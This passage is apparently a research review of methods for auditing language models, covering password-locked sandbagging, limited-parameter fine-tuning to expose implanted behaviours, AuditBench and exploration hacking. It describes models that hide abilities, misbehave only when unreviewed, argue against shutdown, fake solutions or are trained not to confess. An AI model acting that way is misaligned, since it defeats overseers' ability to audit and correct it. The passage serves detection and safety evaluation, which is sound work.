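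Training on one demonstration can also teach a model something it didn't know. In the noughts-and-crosses test, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. Most models reached nearly 100% after training on one game, whether or not they had a hidden ability.

The results for the model that hid only its skill at hacking challenges are harder to interpret. The password raised its score on those challenges by 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by 35. Removing the lock alone can't explain the other 22 points. The demonstration may have taught the model something, or brought out an ability that the model didn't normally show even with the password.

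### Training a random fraction of the parameters

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviours rather than abilities. Almost any chat model can write a flattering or incomplete answer if someone asks for one. An auditor wants to know whether the model tends to do so unasked, perhaps only in a situation that the auditor hasn't thought of testing. The method works as follows:

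1. Collect a few hundred examples that openly show the behaviour, without the situation that triggers it.
2. Choose a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters and freeze the rest.
3. Fine-tune on the examples, usually for 100 steps, while another language model scores how strongly new answers show the behaviour.
4. Repeat with other fractions, with all the parameters, and with controls.

The main measure, which Kane and colleagues call recovered elicitability, is

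$$R(p) = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all the parameters}}$$

The control can be a model that lacks the behaviour, or the same model trained on a different behaviour. If the model already has the tendency, it should reach a high $R$ at a smaller fraction than the control does.

| Behaviour tested | Control | Fractions with the clearest difference |
|---|---|---|
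| Five implanted in Qwen3-8B | Matched models without them | 3–10% for most, 10–50% for laziness |
| Seven from AuditBench, in Qwen3-14B | The original Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
| Distress in Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 15–25% |
| Distress in Gemma-3-27B | Answering in Greek, mentioning birds | 5%: $R$ = 0.89 against 0.00 for both |
| Fabricated code execution in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Angry outbursts, recommending hard drugs | 5%: $R$ = 0.64 against 0.00 for both |

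### Implanted behaviours

The five pairs give the cleanest comparison. Each organism misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. One endorsed users' faulty reasoning, one ignored obvious dangers, one left lists unfinished, one argued against shutting AI systems down, and one recommended short-term pleasures. Each control was trained on the same kinds of instruction but learned to answer well every time. Ten types of probing prompt did not distinguish the organisms from their controls. After 5% of the parameters were trained, every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did.

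An auditor would rarely have such a well-matched control, so Kane and colleagues also trained every organism on all five behaviours. At 5%, four of the five organisms came close to the score from full training on their own behaviour, but not on the other four behaviours.

Laziness was the exception, as all the organisms struggled to learn it, including the one that already had it. Kane and colleagues suspect that the format of the task is the cause, since the other behaviours all appear in ordinary prose. The training signal may also be weak. If a lazy answer translates six of ten sentences correctly and then stops, a diligent model would also write nearly every token in it. Only the early ending is different, so most of the loss is unrelated to laziness.

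In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B, such as inventing citations or secretly favouring one country's interests. They combined two ways of implanting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gives 56 models. They also released versions based on Qwen3-14B, which Kane and colleagues used.

This test didn't require an exact description of the behaviour. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed companies' internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. For a model that faked solutions to impossible programming tasks, the examples recommended copying from a forbidden answer archive. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did.

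Kane and colleagues chose these seven models from 13 candidates because they clearly showed their documented behaviour when triggered. Each had to show it on more than half of the trigger prompts, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its lead over the original model had to exceed 20 percentage points. The team set these criteria in advance, which prevented them from picking the models on which the method happened to work. But the result provides little evidence about weak or rare tendencies, which an ordinary audit is most likely to miss.

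The control is also weaker here than in the five pairs, because the original Qwen3-14B had none of the extra training that the AuditBench models received. That training might make a model easier to push towards odd behaviour in general. An AuditBench model with an unrelated behaviour would be a fairer control.

### Behaviours nobody implanted

Soligo and colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that Gemma-3-27B sometimes expresses what looks like emotional distress after several turns of conversation. Kane and colleagues trained the model on 450 distressed answers to puzzles. With 15–25% of the adapter's parameters, Gemma reached the same level of apparent distress as after full training, but Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B did not reach their own full-training levels.

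The ratio $R$ somewhat overstates Gemma's result in the comparison with other behaviours. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemma scored 15 for distress before any training, 35 after training 5% of the parameters and 39 after training all of them. An untrained Gemma would already have an $R$ of $15/39 = 0.38$. Training 5% of the parameters recovered $(35 - 15)/(39 - 15)$, or 83%, of the gap between the untrained and fully trained scores.

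The score after full training is also an unstable ceiling, because it peaked at 61 after 20 steps and then fell. Measured against that peak, 5% of the parameters recovered only 43% of the gap. Gemma still differs clearly from the controls under any of these definitions, because its scores for Greek and birds stayed below 1 with 5% of the parameters.

For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Kane and colleagues could compare their results with a large automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), which had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code. The search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users in about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs in about 920,000. All three behaviours scored at most 1 before fine-tuning, so the starting score hardly affects $R$ here. Outbursts first appeared at 10% of the parameters, with an $R$ of 0.24, and drug recommendations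 at 15%, with an $R$ of 0.11.

The agreement is encouraging, but the three behaviours may not be equally hard to learn. A false claim to have run code can appear in a normal, helpful answer. An angry outburst is very different from such an answer, and Qwen's safety training probably discouraged it. The examples also came from different models, as Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote those for fabricated execution and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote those for the other two behaviours. Control datasets on which Qwen starts with the same loss would make the comparison fairer.

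### Why a middle range works

If training changes too few parameters, neither the model nor the control learns anything. If it changes enough of them, both learn whatever the examples show. The difference is visible only in between. Suppose that a hidden behaviour needs 4% of the parameters to reach half its full score and a control behaviour needs 16%, and that both follow a logistic curve with a steepness of 2:

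| Fraction trained | Hidden behaviour | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 4% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 8% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

At 100%, $R$ equals 1 for every model by definition, so only the raw scores can show whether a difference remains.

The useful fractions still involve many parameters. A rank-32 adapter on all of Gemma's attention and feedforward matrices has more than 200 million, so 5% is over 10 million, whereas Donoway and colleagues could close up to half of a gap with tens of weights. Ten million parameters could store the text of 450 examples many times over, even at one bit each, so learning a behaviour with that many does not show that the model already had it. The evidence for that comes entirely from the difference between the model and its controls.

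The large number may reflect the speed of learning more than storage. In a small training step, each trained parameter contributes a little to the fall in the loss, so training a random 5% of the parameters should produce about 5% of the fall from training them all. At first, 100 such steps would achieve about as much as 5 steps of full training. AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. For Gemma that rate was 0.0001, so a parameter could move by only about 0.01 in 100 steps, and training a few dozen parameters could do little to change the model's behaviour.

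On this account, freezing most parameters slows training enough to reveal a head start. Training all of them at a lower learning rate, or scoring the model after every step, might reveal it just as well. Kane and colleagues find that the fraction of parameters trained is critical, but when the learning rate and number of steps are fixed, that fraction also determines how fast the model learns. An earlier study by Clymer and colleagues (2024) used learning speed to detect models that only pretended to be aligned.

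### What an auditor would still need

Limited-parameter fine-tuning can only test for a behaviour that the auditor has thought of and can illustrate with examples. It doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, and nobody knows how closely the examples have to match the behaviour. The auditor also has to choose what fraction of the parameters to train, and the best fraction varied between tests. An auditor who tries eight fractions and reports the largest difference will sometimes report one that arose by chance.

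Kane and colleagues did not measure how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, or compare it with other tools in a realistic audit. Such a comparison could follow AuditBench, in which Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools and ten guesses about each model's behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Most of that tool's benefit disappeared on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Kane and colleagues used Qwen models of this difficult kind, but their method started with examples related to the right answer, whereas the investigator started with no hint.

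Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence on their own but didn't help the investigator, which ignored or misread it. Clear learning curves may therefore not be enough to improve an audit.

### When failure is evidence of absence

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what an evaluator must assume to treat failed fine-tuning as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Experiments on models with known hidden behaviours show how each of these assumptions can fail.

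To expose a hidden ability, the training has to cover the tasks on which the model underperforms. Taylor and colleagues' blue team tested a model that hid its hacking skill, but trained it only on other tasks. They saw no improvement on the hacking challenges and wrongly classified the model as harmless, although one demonstration of a hacking task would have exposed it.

The training signal also has to penalize underperformance. The locked models trained on Llama-7B's answers did not reach their full ability, because better answers would not have lowered their loss. The same problem arises when a model can do a task better than any available demonstrator.

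Finally, training has to remove the underperformance it penalizes. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report cases in *Exploration Hacking* where RL failed to bring out an ability known to be present, although supervised fine-tuning on example traces quickly recovered it. Supervised fine-tuning can also fail, as it did with the biographies Allen-Zhu and Li's models had memorized.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often the method misses abilities that are present. Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds, and the method misses a quarter of hidden abilities but never finds one that isn't there. After a failed attempt, the chance that the ability is present is

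$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5} = 20\%$$

Researchers can estimate a method's miss rate by testing it on models with known hidden behaviours, but they need many such models. A method that succeeds on ten out of ten models could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The estimate also applies only to abilities hidden in a similar way, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises on its own.

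A failed attempt to draw out an ability is easier to interpret if the worry is that someone else will fine-tune the model. The evaluator then only has to show that this person couldn't bring out the ability, not that the model lacks it. Redwood Research argues that this depends on how the two sides compare in labour and skill. If a large expert team fails with good data and plenty of computing power, that is strong evidence that a lone amateur would also fail with the same model and the methods known at the time. If the weights are public, the evidence weakens as better methods appear.
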